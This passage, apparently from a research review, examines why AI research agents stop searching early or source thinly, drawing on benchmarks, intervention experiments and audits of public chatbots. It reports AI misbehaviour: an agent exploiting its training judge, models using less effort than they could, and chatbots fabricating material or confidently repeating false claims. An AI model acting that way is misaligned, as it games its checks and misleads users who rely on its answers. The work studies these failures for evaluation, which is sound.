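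In ResearchRubrics, 45–50% of all failures were on synthesis or on implicit requirements, which are points an informed reader would expect without asking. An expert could use either category to require a report to mention conflicting evidence. ResearchRubrics is therefore better suited to rewarding disclosure than a benchmark with only fixed questions about style and content, though its published category scores don't measure disclosure separately.

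The most recent results come from the food-delivery company Meituan, whose LongCat Team (2026), in *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, compared its own system with three commercial products:

| System | DeepResearch Bench | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics | Citation quality in ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat | 55.25 | 51.35 | 79.83 | 65.00 |
| ChatGPT | 54.95 | 47.16 | 74.21 | 64.43 |
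| Claude | 53.43 | 48.18 | 72.91 | 67.27 |
| Gemini | 50.21 | 46.72 | 64.92 | 32.71 |

LongCat leads on all three overall scores, but not on citation quality. The team cautions that the results don't establish statistical significance, and the 0.30-point lead on DeepResearch Bench is too small to mean much.

LongCat's design addresses some causes of shallow research. Several planning agents search separately before they settle on an outline, because early findings can otherwise steer all the later searches. Other agents then research and write one section each, and an editor reads the assembled draft and identifies conflicts between sections. The agents that make the editor's changes can use only facts and citations already in the draft, so they can't search for a source that would resolve a conflict. They could still tell the reader about the conflict, but none of the overall scores shows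 whether they do.

### Why short answers remain useful

Rubrics depend on a judge that can be wrong. When Sharma and colleagues required a yes or no for each criterion, the language-model judges' agreement with human experts was 0.72–0.76, where 1 is perfect. Allowing partial credit lowered it to 0.53–0.57. Adding short examples to the criteria improved agreement by a few points, but having a language model expand the criteria reduced it by 15–20 points.

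Longer reports also tended to score higher, with a correlation between length and score of about 0.24–0.28 for the Gemini and OpenAI products. Sharma and colleagues reasonably suggest that longer reports cover more criteria, so the correlation doesn't prove that judges favour length for its own sake. They say that separating the two explanations would require varying a report's length without changing its information. Under either explanation, training on these scores would reward an agent for writing more.

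An agent can exploit a judge during training too. Shao and colleagues found that some of their agent's attempts at a literature survey contained code, which the first rubric didn't cover. Later versions of the rubric did, which made the code less common. They also found that the training runs with the highest reward didn't necessarily do best on outside benchmarks, possibly because the agent had learned the preferences of one judge.

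When a benchmark checks for an exact answer, fluent writing does little to hide a mistake. If a bridge opened in 1933, "1931" is wrong however well the agent describes the bridge's history. A lucky guess can still earn full marks on one question, but an agent can't answer hundreds of difficult questions correctly by guessing.

Two baselines in the DR Tulu experiments show that short-answer benchmarks can detect improvements in search. Qwen3-8B received a fixed set of search results in one baseline and could search for itself with DR Tulu's tools in the other. Letting it search raised its average on short questions from 26.8% to 47.5%. Its average on the four report benchmarks fell from 36.5 to 31.9, and only its score on the citation-heavy benchmark improved. The model was evidently finding more of the facts it needed, but a developer who looked only at the average report score would have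 concluded that letting it search had made it worse.

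## Intervention tests that separate inability from a trained habit

An agent that scores poorly on a research benchmark may have been unable to do better, or it may have stopped when it could have gone on. The score alone doesn't show which. Experimenters can try to find out by changing one thing about a run, such as the instructions or the number of searches, and seeing whether the research gets deeper. If adding one plain sentence to the prompt makes a shallow run thorough, the agent probably already had the ability.

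### What each explanation predicts

The table gives rough predictions for five such changes. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. Light retraining is brief further training on relatively few examples.

| Change | Inability | Trained habit | Company setting | Effort minimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the agent to continue | More searches, little better evidence | Better evidence | Better evidence, unless a cap blocks the searches | Just enough extra work to comply |
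| Allowing a larger budget | Stops at the wrong points, as before | Little change, because the agent stops short of its limit | Deeper research, if the old limit was what stopped it | Little change |
| Giving an explicit standard of sufficiency | The agent misapplies it | The agent applies it and improves | Improvement up to the cap | Improvement only where something checks the work |
| Comparing with an earlier checkpoint | The earlier version is no better | The earlier version is more thorough on similar tasks | No difference under the same settings | The earlier version works harder, even on unrelated tasks |
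| Retraining lightly | Slow gains on familiar questions | Quick gains that carry over to new questions | Little change while the setting remains | Gains on the retrained task, shortcuts elsewhere |

Suppose the assistant has read two of the eight copied websites and is about to answer 1931, but the user tells it to keep looking. If it can't tell copies from independent sources, it will probably open more copies and become surer of 1931. If it merely has a bad habit, it should think of the county record and look for it. If the company allows only two searches, it can't run a third. An effort minimizer might open one more website and stop. Inability and effort minimization could therefore look similar, so an experimenter would have to read the queries as well as count them.

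Raising the limit from two searches to ten should help only if the assistant stopped because of the limit. Another test might give the assistant an explicit standard, such as "Answer only when you have found the original record, or two sources that did not take the date from each other." An assistant with a bad habit could follow this standard, but one that can't trace where a page got its facts would count two of the websites as independent and still answer 1931.

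To compare checkpoints, experimenters would run the versions from before and after reinforcement learning with the same prompt, search engine and limits. If the earlier version found the county record more often, training would be the likely cause. Outsiders rarely have both versions, and if they compare a product on two dates, the difference may come from a changed product setting instead of a changed model. For the last test, experimenters could retrain the assistant on a few hundred good runs about other bridges. Quick improvement on this bridge would suggest a habit. To tell a habit from effort minimization, they would also have to try the assistant on an unrelated task.

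Each of these tests is confounded. For example, the standard quoted above demands more work but also explains what good evidence looks like, so an assistant that improves may have learned something from the prompt. One control would be to give the same explanation but ask the assistant to be quick. If its research still improved, the explanation probably mattered more than the demand for more work.

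Extra searches return misleading pages as well as useful ones. If an assistant willingly runs ten more searches and finds ten more copies of the same page, it will look incapable of better research, although the search engine is part of the cause. Forcing extra searches also did little for the Search-R1 agent in the experiments by Yang and colleagues.

A failed prompt doesn't prove inability. A different wording might have worked, or the scoring may have missed the improvement, as perhaps happened when *ConflictScore* asked models for caution. But if an assistant finds the county record after being told only to "keep looking", it has shown that it can.

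### Making an agent answer or search

In *To Search or Not to Search*, Zhang and colleagues intervene on single decisions. After an agent finishes a run, they return to a point where it chose to search and tell it that it has all the information it needs and must answer immediately. If the forced answer is right, they count the search as over-search. If the run ended with a wrong answer, they return to the point where the agent chose to answer and tell it to search again.

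The forced answers are a real test, but the paper's measure of under-search doesn't use the forced searches. It counts every wrong final answer as under-search, on the assumption that the agent lacked information. That includes wrong answers from an agent that retrieved the county record but misread it, and from an agent that could never have found the record. The measure therefore mixes inability with early stopping. A better measure would count only the wrong answers that another search turns into right ones. Zhang and colleagues ran such searches, but used them to make training examples.

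The over-search measure has its own problems. An agent that guesses which of two bridges is older will be right half the time, and each lucky guess makes the search look unnecessary. This may be why the over-search rate was 73.8% on comparison questions and 31.9% on questions where each search depends on the last. The measure also counts corroboration as over-search, such as looking up the county record when the assistant would already answer 1933 from one web page.

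One experiment compares checkpoints of two Qwen2.5 models from before and after outcome training with the Search-R1 recipe. The third question set, 2WikiMultiHopQA, requires the agent to link facts from several documents.

| Model and questions | Searches per question | Right answers | Over-search rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Natural Questions | 1.14 → 2.01 | 17.4% → 38.1% | 12.7% → 32.8% |
| 7B, HotpotQA | 1.82 → 2.64 | 19.7% → 40.7% | 17.1% → 30.2% |
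| 7B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 2.34 → 3.20 | 25.3% → 45.7% | 27.2% → 39.2% |
| 14B, Natural Questions | 1.71 → 1.02 | 26.0% → 44.0% | 19.3% → 32.3% |
| 14B, HotpotQA | 2.17 → 1.46 | 29.2% → 42.1% | 22.0% → 29.3% |
| 14B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 2.55 → 2.17 | 34.5% → 56.9% | 23.6% → 32.0% |

Training made the 7B model search more and the 14B model search less on all three sets. The paper concludes that outcome rewards make agents search too much, but it cites only the 7B model to support this. As predicted, the earlier checkpoint of the 14B model searched more, but it was also much less accurate, so the searches that training removed can't have helped much. By these figures, outcome training has no consistent effect on how much an agent searches.

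The over-search rate rose even where searching fell, probably in part because accuracy improved. A more accurate agent gives more right answers when forced to answer, so more of its searches look unnecessary.

The paper's text and table report these effects in the same direction but with different figures, so their exact sizes are uncertain. For the 7B model on Natural Questions, the text reports that accuracy rose from 19.0% to 41.0% and under-search fell from 67.2% to 50.5%, but the table gives the fall in under-search as 76.5% to 52.1%. In the table, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy and under-search rate on Natural Questions also add up to 107%, which is impossible if both are shares of the same questions under the same standard of correctness.

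On HotpotQA questions that need two supporting facts, an agent averaged 2.53 searches and answered 52.0% correctly. On those that need five or more, it averaged 2.80 searches and answered 30.0% correctly. The agent hardly searched more when it needed much more evidence, and this result doesn't depend on how the paper defines under-search. The agent may have settled on an answer too soon, or it may not have known what else to look for.

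Zhang and colleagues also tested whether their agent could judge its own knowledge. For each search, they asked it to answer the query from memory and, separately, to say whether it could. It said it could for 57.5% of the unnecessary searches and 48.6% of the useful ones, but its answers were right only 23.6% and 14.2% of the time. An agent that overrates its memory this much will stop searching at the wrong times even if it has no tendency to avoid work.

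### Retraining the decision to stop

Zhang and colleagues also used the replays for light retraining. They paired each bad decision with the better one from the replay and trained the agents on 20,000 of these pairs by direct preference optimization. On Natural Questions, the 7B agent's accuracy rose from 38.1% to 39.4% and its searches fell from 2.01 to 1.90 per question.

A variant that used only the pairs favouring another search raised the number of searches to 2.22 and cut the under-search rate from 52.1% to 44.1%, but accuracy rose only to 38.7%. If the under-search category contains only wrong answers, most of the answers that left it didn't become right. Some of those runs may have ended without an answer. Either way, a little retraining changed how much the agent searched but barely changed how often it was right, which points to a missing skill as well as a habit.

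The retraining also taught the agent a search method, because the prompt used to produce the preferred searches told it to make a plan, name the gap in its knowledge, check its earlier reasoning and write a specific query that didn't repeat an old one. A larger improvement would therefore have been hard to interpret. The agent might have learned the method instead of losing a bad habit.

*CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) used more carefully matched examples. In its main task, a simulated doctor questions a simulated patient, and after each reply a model decides whether to continue or to hand the conversation to another model for a diagnosis. The training examples come in pairs that differ only in the last question and reply. In one example, the reply raises the rate of correct diagnosis by at least 50%, so the model should stop. In the other, the reply leaves the rate below 30%, so the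 model should continue. For the bridge question, a similar pair would be two runs that are identical except that the last search returns the county record in one and another copied website in the other.

The starting model, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, seldom stopped, however much the patient had revealed. After training on ordinary examples of good stopping, it became more likely to stop as the conversation grew longer, apparently regardless of content. After training on the pairs, it tended to stop when the decisive fact arrived. These patterns come from three conversations plotted in the paper, but a larger test is consistent with them. On 102 conversations from such pairs, the starting model made the right decision 56.7% of the time and the model trained on the pairs 84.9%, where guessing would give about 50%.

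Retraining alone can't show whether a model lacked the skill or wasn't using it, so Liu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict the right decision from each model's internal activations. The classifier was right 58.1% of the time for the starting model, which gives little sign of unused knowledge about when to stop. The test covered only about 31 conversations, and the uncertainty range is 41% to 74%. For a model this small, inability is the more likely explanation.

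Every one of the ordinary examples stopped at the right point, yet the model learned a bad rule from them. Shallow research could also arise this way, without any reward for brevity. If an assistant's demonstrations mostly end after two or three pages because the questions were easy, it could learn to stop that early on hard questions too.

The skill partly transferred to dermatology cases, which differed from the training cases. The model trained on pairs still did better than stopping after a fixed number of questions, but by a smaller margin. The starting model and the one trained on ordinary examples did worse than the fixed rule. On competition mathematics, the same method improved accuracy while shortening the reasoning, so a good stopping decision sometimes means doing less work.

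### Searching on after judging the results useless

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (October 2026) separately measures how an agent rates its search results and what it does next. The experimenters gave agents HotpotQA questions and, in some runs, a broken search tool that returned only paragraphs from other questions. Each agent had eight actions. After each result, they asked a copy of the agent whether the result was useful or useless, so the question couldn't influence the run.

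The agents called the broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time, but after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents each answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of its 284 questions at that point. When the experimenters made it answer, it got 114 of the 284 right, so it had often kept searching when it already knew the answer from memory.

This is over-search, the opposite of shallow research, but it bears on the same explanations. An agent with a general tendency to save effort would have taken the answer it already had. The results also show that a test of judgement alone doesn't measure the ability to research.

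The experimenters then changed the conditions one at a time:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Permission to answer from memory | One small model stopped earlier, often before the tool had a chance to recover; two others hardly changed |
| Stating the limit of eight actions, with a counter | Small models answered mostly on the last action |
| Doubling the stated limit | Small models moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth, with no gain in accuracy on a broken tool |
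| Adding a price of 0.05 per search, against 1 for a right answer | Small models still waited for the deadline |
| Stating a rule to answer after five useless results in a row | Two of four open models followed it, and only partly |
| Showing the agent its running count of useless results | Small models still didn't stop because of the count |
| Having software enforce the rule | Average success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for five agents |

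The agents with a running count didn't need to remember how many results had been useless, and the agents with the stated rule didn't need to work out when to stop. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* concludes that the missing step is integration, which means turning a series of judgements into a decision. It is debatable whether the models are unable to do this. No prompt reliably produced the step in the small models, as we would expect if they were unable, but Claude Sonnet 5 partly managed it without any prompting. A better prompt or suitable training might produce it in other models too.

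A larger budget also gave misleading results here. When the limit doubled, the agents that had been told their limit ran twice as many searches, but they were still querying the same broken tool, so the higher count did not mean deeper research.

More reasoning had the reverse effect. When its tool was broken, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions with its reasoning mode on and 11% with it off. When the tool was set to recover after two failures, the model with reasoning on answered 47% of questions before seeing any real result. An effort setting that increases reasoning can therefore make an agent search less.

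The Search-R1 agent made both errors. With the broken tool, it answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and kept searching until it ran out of actions on 45%. At a given point in a run, a longer series of failures didn't make it more likely to stop. Outcome training hadn't taught it to stop because searches were failing, which fits a missing skill better than a consistent preference for short or long searches.

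The bridge question is harder than these tests in one respect. The copied websites are on topic and state a date, so an agent would probably call them useful, whereas paragraphs about unrelated subjects are easy to dismiss. The agents also recognized 76–97% of on-topic paragraphs as useless when the experimenters had removed the crucial facts, but those paragraphs contained no answer, rather than a wrong one like the date on the copied websites.

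### Supplying a standard or several hypotheses

*Don't Stop Early* describes a business research system that divides a request into objectives. Its agents keep collecting information for each objective until they meet explicit conditions for sufficiency. The system performed best overall among those compared, both on DeepResearch Bench and on sales reports that account executives assessed. *Don't Stop Early* reports, from tests that removed parts of the system, that most of the gains came from the sufficiency conditions and from controls on which findings the agents share.

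Models that can go deeper once they have a standard have at least some of the skills that thorough research needs. But the system does part of the work by planning the objectives and keeping the agents from finishing early, much as the enforced rule did for the agents with the broken tool. The content of the standard matters too, because "the opening year, with a source" would let the assistant stop at the first copied website, while requiring the original record would not.

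Agents can also go wrong by choosing a direction too early. *Explore Before Committing* (Zhou, Chen et al., 2026) examined failed runs on samples of 300 questions from each of several benchmarks and labelled each failure by the first mistake the agent couldn't recover from. About 78% of the failures on BrowseComp began with a poor choice of what to explore, compared with about 6% on GAIA, a benchmark of varied assistant tasks. Telling an agent that has made this mistake to continue wouldn't help much, because it may run many more searches, all in the wrong direction.

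On BrowseComp, the most successful runs both investigated specific candidates and switched between them. Runs succeeded 25% of the time when they investigated specific candidates but rarely switched, and 26% when they switched often but kept to vague queries. This is a correlation, and good candidates may be easier to form on easier questions.

Zhou and colleagues then tested a remedy called HypoSearch. When several directions look plausible, one agent writes up to five hypotheses and a separate search starts from each. Another agent compares the evidence, then either answers or proposes better hypotheses. On a small subset of BrowseComp, this raised Qwen3.5-122B's score from 46.7% to 60.0%. In the bridge example, one search might assume that the websites are right and another that they all copied a misprint. The second search would lead to the county record, but only if the agent had included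 the misprint among its hypotheses.

The extra searching accounts for most of that gain. The ordinary agent, run five times, scored 58.3% when its most confident answer was kept and 56.7% by majority vote. If the test set had 60 questions, which would fit all the scores, HypoSearch beat the best ordinary method by one question. But it used about 29% fewer tool calls than majority voting with this model.

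The model did about ten points better with five ordinary runs than with one, without any advice or training. Some single-run failures were therefore not due to inability. They may not be due to a habit either, since repeated attempts improve almost any process that is partly random.

### Measuring unused ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, a study led by Google DeepMind, measured directly how much of their ability models use. The study defines goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. In slightly simplified notation, the measure is

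$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{E[R_{\mathrm{actual}}] - E[R_{\mathrm{random}}]}{E[R_{\mathrm{able}}] - E[R_{\mathrm{random}}]}$$

Here $R_{\mathrm{actual}}$ is the model's result on a task, $R_{\mathrm{random}}$ is the result of acting at random, $R_{\mathrm{able}}$ is the best result the model's abilities would allow, and $E$ is the average over many runs. Suppose an assistant dates 50 of 100 bridges correctly, and random choices would get 20 right. If tests of its separate skills suggest that it could have dated 80 correctly, its goal-directedness is 30/60, or 0.5. If they suggest that it could have dated only 50, its goal-directedness is 1, and its score of 50 reflects inability alone.

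The tasks involve stacking up to five toy blocks. In one, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The instructions say the model can measure repeatedly, and averaging four measurements halves the typical error. Everitt and colleagues first asked the models only to estimate a block's height, then used the errors in those estimates to simulate the towers the models should have been able to build.

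Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Most models also built worse towers than their measuring ability allowed. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without doing so. The length of the text in the larger task didn't explain the drop. An assistant could likewise check a source well when that is its whole task but skip the check when answering a question.

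Everitt and colleagues also tried a prompt that encouraged the model to "really go for it". The prompt contained no advice about method, so it could motivate the model without teaching it. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better with this prompt and worse with one saying that the answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well below the level its abilities predicted.

This comes closer than other work on these interventions to supporting effort minimization. The models ranked similarly across several tasks, including one in which they had to decide whether to rebuild a fallen tower, so the shortfall looks like a fairly general trait. But Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their output short and finish promptly. A model that measures each block once could be carrying that trained habit over to block stacking. The models date from early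 2025 or earlier, and the results exclude reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies.

The measure also assumes that a model that can do each part of a task can see how to combine them. If it can't, poor planning will look like low motivation. Judging by the logs, the models nearly always understood the approach. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly warns that consistent failure may reflect limited capability, so it combines behavioural tests with probes of a model's internal activations.

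*Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, 2025) gives a less careful demonstration of unused ability. Ma and Liu gave models from OpenAI and DeepSeek three requests for long or many-part answers and called omissions laziness. Asked for 1,000 words, GPT-4o wrote 326. When also told to be as detailed as possible, it wrote 988, so it could produce the length. But the temperature was also higher with the added instruction, which makes the model's word choice more random, so the comparison changed two things at once.

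The instruction didn't always work. GPT-4o gave five challenges in AI alignment, in 299 words, when asked for at least eight. With the instruction, its answer was slightly shorter, at 269 words. Ma and Liu suggest that preference training taught the models to be brief. Omissions can also arise without a preference for brevity, as their own discussion implies. If a model has a 90% chance of meeting each of ten requirements, and its lapses are independent, it will meet all ten only about 35% of the time. Three prompts can't distinguish between these explanations, and none of them involved searching.

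Work on newer models gives some reason to doubt that stopping research early saves effort overall. *DoGBench* examined 1,267 attempts by agents, including ones running GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, to update software documentation. In 33.1% of them, the agent missed decisive evidence and filled the gap with a plausible assumption. In 30.1%, it stopped searching at the first plausible page to edit. But these attempts weren't clearly shorter than the others in turns or text. An agent could stop investigating early and then spend a long time drafting and revising an incomplete account.

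The agents also didn't work noticeably harder on harder tasks. Within each agent, the correlation between a task's difficulty and the number of tool actions was 0.03, and the correlation with the amount of text processed was about the same. An agent that saved effort wherever it could get away with it should at least have spent less on the easy tasks. An agent that couldn't tell which tasks were hard would produce this pattern, and so would one with a fixed routine. *DoGBench* tried prompts and checklists against these faults only informally, without a baseline for comparison, so it can't show which of the two the agents were. (Two of its authors work for a company that sells documentation agents.)

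## Audits of assistants in public use

An audit tests a public assistant as its users find it, whereas experimenters in the intervention tests controlled what the agent was told and how much it could search. Auditors type in questions, collect the answers and grade them. They can't swap the model or the search engine, and they rarely see the searches behind an answer.

Most of the large audits concern news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union had 22 public broadcasters, including the BBC, put questions to four assistants. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, from Columbia University's Tow Center, gave AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims. Its reports include *AI False Information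 Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) and *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Suzgun, Shen and colleagues wrote the questions for *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) from same-day BBC reports. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran.

| Audit | Date of test | Products | Questions | Judges | Main result |
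|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tow Center | February 2025 | 8 AI search tools | 200 excerpts, 1,600 queries | Researchers, by hand | Over 60% answered incorrectly |
| EBU | May–June 2025 | Free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity | 30 shared questions, 2,709 graded answers | Broadcasters' journalists | 45% had a significant problem |
| NewsGuard | August 2025 | 10 chatbots | 10 false claims | NewsGuard's researchers | 35% repeated the claim |
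| NewsGuard | January 2026 | 11 chatbots | 10 false claims | NewsGuard's researchers | Over 28% repeated the claim |
| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | 6 chatbots | 2,100, mostly or all multiple choice | Answer key | Many chatbots over 90% right |
| NPR | July 2026 | 6 chatbots | 30, on 15 false stories | NPR, using NewsGuard's fact checks | About three quarters of answers debunked the story |

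The results differ so much partly because the questions do. In the EBU audit, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. NewsGuard's tests are harsher by design. According to Mediafax's *Cele mai populare 10 chatbot-uri cu inteligență artificială furnizează utilizatorilor informații false*, a Romanian news report, the company put each claim to the chatbots in a neutral prompt, a prompt that assumed the claim was true, and a malicious prompt meant to get around safeguards. An audit therefore measures how common a failure is on its own questions, which may be very different from what people usually ask.

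### Early stopping

These audits graded answers and links, so they could not directly observe whether an assistant stopped searching too early. The Tow Center's audit came closest. It used excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results, so one sensible search should have been enough. Perplexity still answered 37% of the queries incorrectly, and Grok 3 answered 94% incorrectly.

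The tool may have failed such an easy search because it accepted the first page it found. Its index may also have lacked the article, or the publisher may have blocked its crawler, the program that collects pages for it. In the last two cases, the tool should have declined to answer, so the wrong answers are better evidence of premature confidence than of early stopping.

Out-of-date answers raise the same difficulty. In late May 2025, more than a month after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that Francis was still pope. A second search might have corrected the error. Copilot made the same mistake in an answer to the Dutch broadcaster NOS, but also gave the date of Francis's death. More searching may not have helped there, because Copilot already had the evidence and didn't use it.

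Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organization, asked several models about false claims before and after publishing articles on them, and received misinformation both times. The later errors are more informative because a correction was online by then. The models may have stopped searching too soon, or the search engine may have ranked the correction too low.

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert interviewed by NPR, recommends asking a chatbot to recheck the evidence and sources after its first answer, which resembles the test of telling an agent to continue. In his experience the second answer is usually better, which suggests that some first answers fall short of what the product can do. This is one practitioner's impression, though, without counts or a control.

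To see whether an agent stopped its research early, an auditor needs a record of the whole research process. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, a January 2026 study, examines that process as well as the final report.

### Thin sourcing

Auditors can see thin sourcing more easily because they can open the links. Sourcing was the most common problem in the EBU audit, with significant faults in 31% of answers. Gemini's rate of 72% raised the average considerably. The rate was 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers.

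The journalists judged whether the cited source supported the claim. Like most of the citation formulas, this doesn't test corroboration. In their comments, they gave more detail about how the sources related to one another. Asked about the name "Gulf of America", Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three. The others included a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak. Gemini relied on a Wikipedia page for a claim about Elon Musk. That page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled newspaper article, so a reader couldn't trace the claim to its origin.

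The Tow Center found assistants citing copies of articles instead of the originals. For three of ten *Texas Tribune* articles, Perplexity Pro linked to versions republished on other sites, although Perplexity had a partnership with the newspaper. The republished text may be accurate, but a reader who sees links to both the copy and the original could easily mistake them for two sources.

Propagandists deliberately publish copies of false stories. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* describes NewsGuard's test of a fabricated quotation, in which the leader of Moldova's parliament supposedly compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Six of ten chatbots repeated it as fact. The story came from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, so the case is a real-world counterpart to laboratory tests that plant copies of a claim.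 Copilot had stopped quoting the network's sites in March 2025, but it then used the network's social media posts as sources. Blocking specific sites evidently doesn't teach an assistant to recognize when sources share an origin.

Assistants sometimes trace a claim to its origin. When NPR asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT answered that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. None of the audits in the table counted how often assistants do this. The nearest figure is still from Zhao and colleagues, who traced several citations to one source in a third of Tencent's answers.

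### Unreported conflict

An auditor can notice that an answer omits a disagreement only if they know the disagreement exists. The EBU audit covered such omissions under context, its criterion for whether an answer gives a non-expert enough information and relevant perspectives. Copilot had significant problems with context in 23% of its answers, and the other products had them in about 10% of theirs.

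Those percentages also include missing facts that nobody disputes, so the share of hidden conflicts must be smaller. Some answers clearly left out a conflict. Asked what China exports, Copilot cited an article about a radio debate but reported only one of the two opposing views. The Czech broadcaster's evaluator could check the omission because the cited article included both. In an answer about how Trump calculated his tariffs, Copilot presented the White House's explanation as fact, although several economists had disputed it.

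Where a caveat appears in an answer can matter as much as whether it appears at all. When NPR asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

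NPR counted an answer as a full debunk only if it corrected the claim at the start, accurately analysed the premise or the sources somewhere in the text, and reached the right conclusion. It classed answers that did only some of these things as muddled, and treated them as failures when it calculated how often chatbots debunked a story. This approach is sensible, because a grader who looked only for a mention of doubt would have passed Meta AI.

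DeepTRACE, an audit of research assistants, scores one-sidedness and confidence as well as citation support. This makes it better suited to finding hidden conflicts than a test of false claims is. The right response to a false story is to reject it, but a one-sided answer to a contested question can mislead even when every sentence is accurate.

### Refusals and confidence

Auditors can observe premature confidence directly because refusals and hedges appear in the answers. The Tow Center found that ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer. It therefore gave at least 119 wrong answers without signalling doubt. Copilot, by contrast, declined more queries than it answered.

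The paid tools Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 gave more right answers than their free counterparts, but also more wrong ones, because they declined to answer less often. If the companies had improved the paid tools' research simply by removing limits on effort, one would expect fewer wrong answers.

Assistants refused to answer 17 of the 3,113 questions in the EBU audit, or about 0.5%, counting the extra questions that individual broadcasters added. In the December 2025 study that introduced FINDER and DEFT, Oppo's agent team found a more serious form of the same fault in research agents, which invented material instead of admitting gaps.

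NewsGuard found that between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of chatbot responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%, while the share of non-responses fell from 31% to 0%. It attributes the change to web search, which let chatbots answer questions they had previously declined but also exposed them to unreliable pages.

NewsGuard (2025), in a report on its June tests, counts every response as a false claim, a non-response or a debunk. On that basis, debunks must have risen too, from about 51% to 65%. Whether the products improved depends on how bad a repeated falsehood is. If a debunk earns 1, a refusal 0 and a repeated falsehood −λ, as in the reward arithmetic, the average scores are

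$$0.51 - 0.18\lambda \quad \text{in 2024 and} \quad 0.65 - 0.35\lambda \quad \text{in 2025}$$

The 2024 and 2025 chatbots score equally when λ is about 0.82. A user who thinks a falsehood does as much harm as a debunk does good would slightly prefer the 2024 chatbots, while the 2025 ones would score clearly higher on a benchmark with no penalty for errors. The products changed in the way binary grading rewards, as Kalai and colleagues would predict, but the same thing would have happened if companies had switched on web search because users disliked refusals.

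### Why an audit can't identify the cause

An assistant's answer depends on its model, its search index, the company's settings and the user's prompt. An auditor who gets a bad answer sees only the combined effect of these factors. The EBU states that its research was not designed to separate the factors behind the differences it observed, and several of its results show why separating them would be difficult.

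Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own material where possible. In 54% of Gemini's answers, evaluators found claims about sources that were wrong or impossible to verify, often introduced by a phrase such as "according to [broadcaster]". The EBU suspects that Gemini responded to the instruction by naming the broadcaster without using its material. Gemini might have made fewer such claims without the instruction, so the prompt may partly explain its poor result.

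The cause of Copilot's problems with context is also unclear. The Swedish broadcaster SVT thought they arose because Copilot gave the shortest answers of the four assistants. Short answers could result from preference training, a company's instruction to be brief or a cap on output, and developers' records are a better source than audits for identifying the last two.

Access to sources can also determine what an assistant cites. City AM's *ChatGPT sidelines BBC as AI news skews sources* reports an audit by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, in which Gemini never cited the BBC while Google's AI Overviews cited it in 52.5% of responses. Gemini models also power AI Overviews, so a model's general preference for certain sources is unlikely to explain the gap. Licensing and blocking are more plausible causes. ChatGPT also never cited the BBC, but it cited the *Guardian*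 in 58% of its answers. The *Guardian* has licensing agreements with AI companies, while the BBC has objected to unauthorised use of its reporting.

An assistant's accuracy also depends on the sources available. In NPR's test, Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones. Those sites may have misled it, or there may have been little else online about the stories it got wrong. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools are inaccurate more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

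NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines, checking for each question whether the first page of results offered any relevant link that didn't simply repeat the false story. Chatbots left the story unchallenged least often, search engines more often, and the AI summaries above search results most often. The chatbots' lower rate suggests that they don't just pass on the top results. But the summaries had the same kind of results to work with and did worse, so product design probably matters a good deal.

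### What has changed since the early audits

The BBC ran the first version of the broadcasters' study on answers from December 2024. The EBU compares its results with the BBC's part of the later study:

| Significant problem with | December 2024, 362 answers | May–June 2025, 237 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Distinguishing opinion from fact | 12% | 3% |

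If the answers were independent, chance alone would rarely produce a fall from 51% to 37% in samples of this size, though it could well explain the smaller fall in accuracy. The first round used paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, while the second used free ones. The BBC and EBU also had to choose the later questions further in advance, so fewer of them concerned fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. Some of the improvement may therefore come from easier questions.

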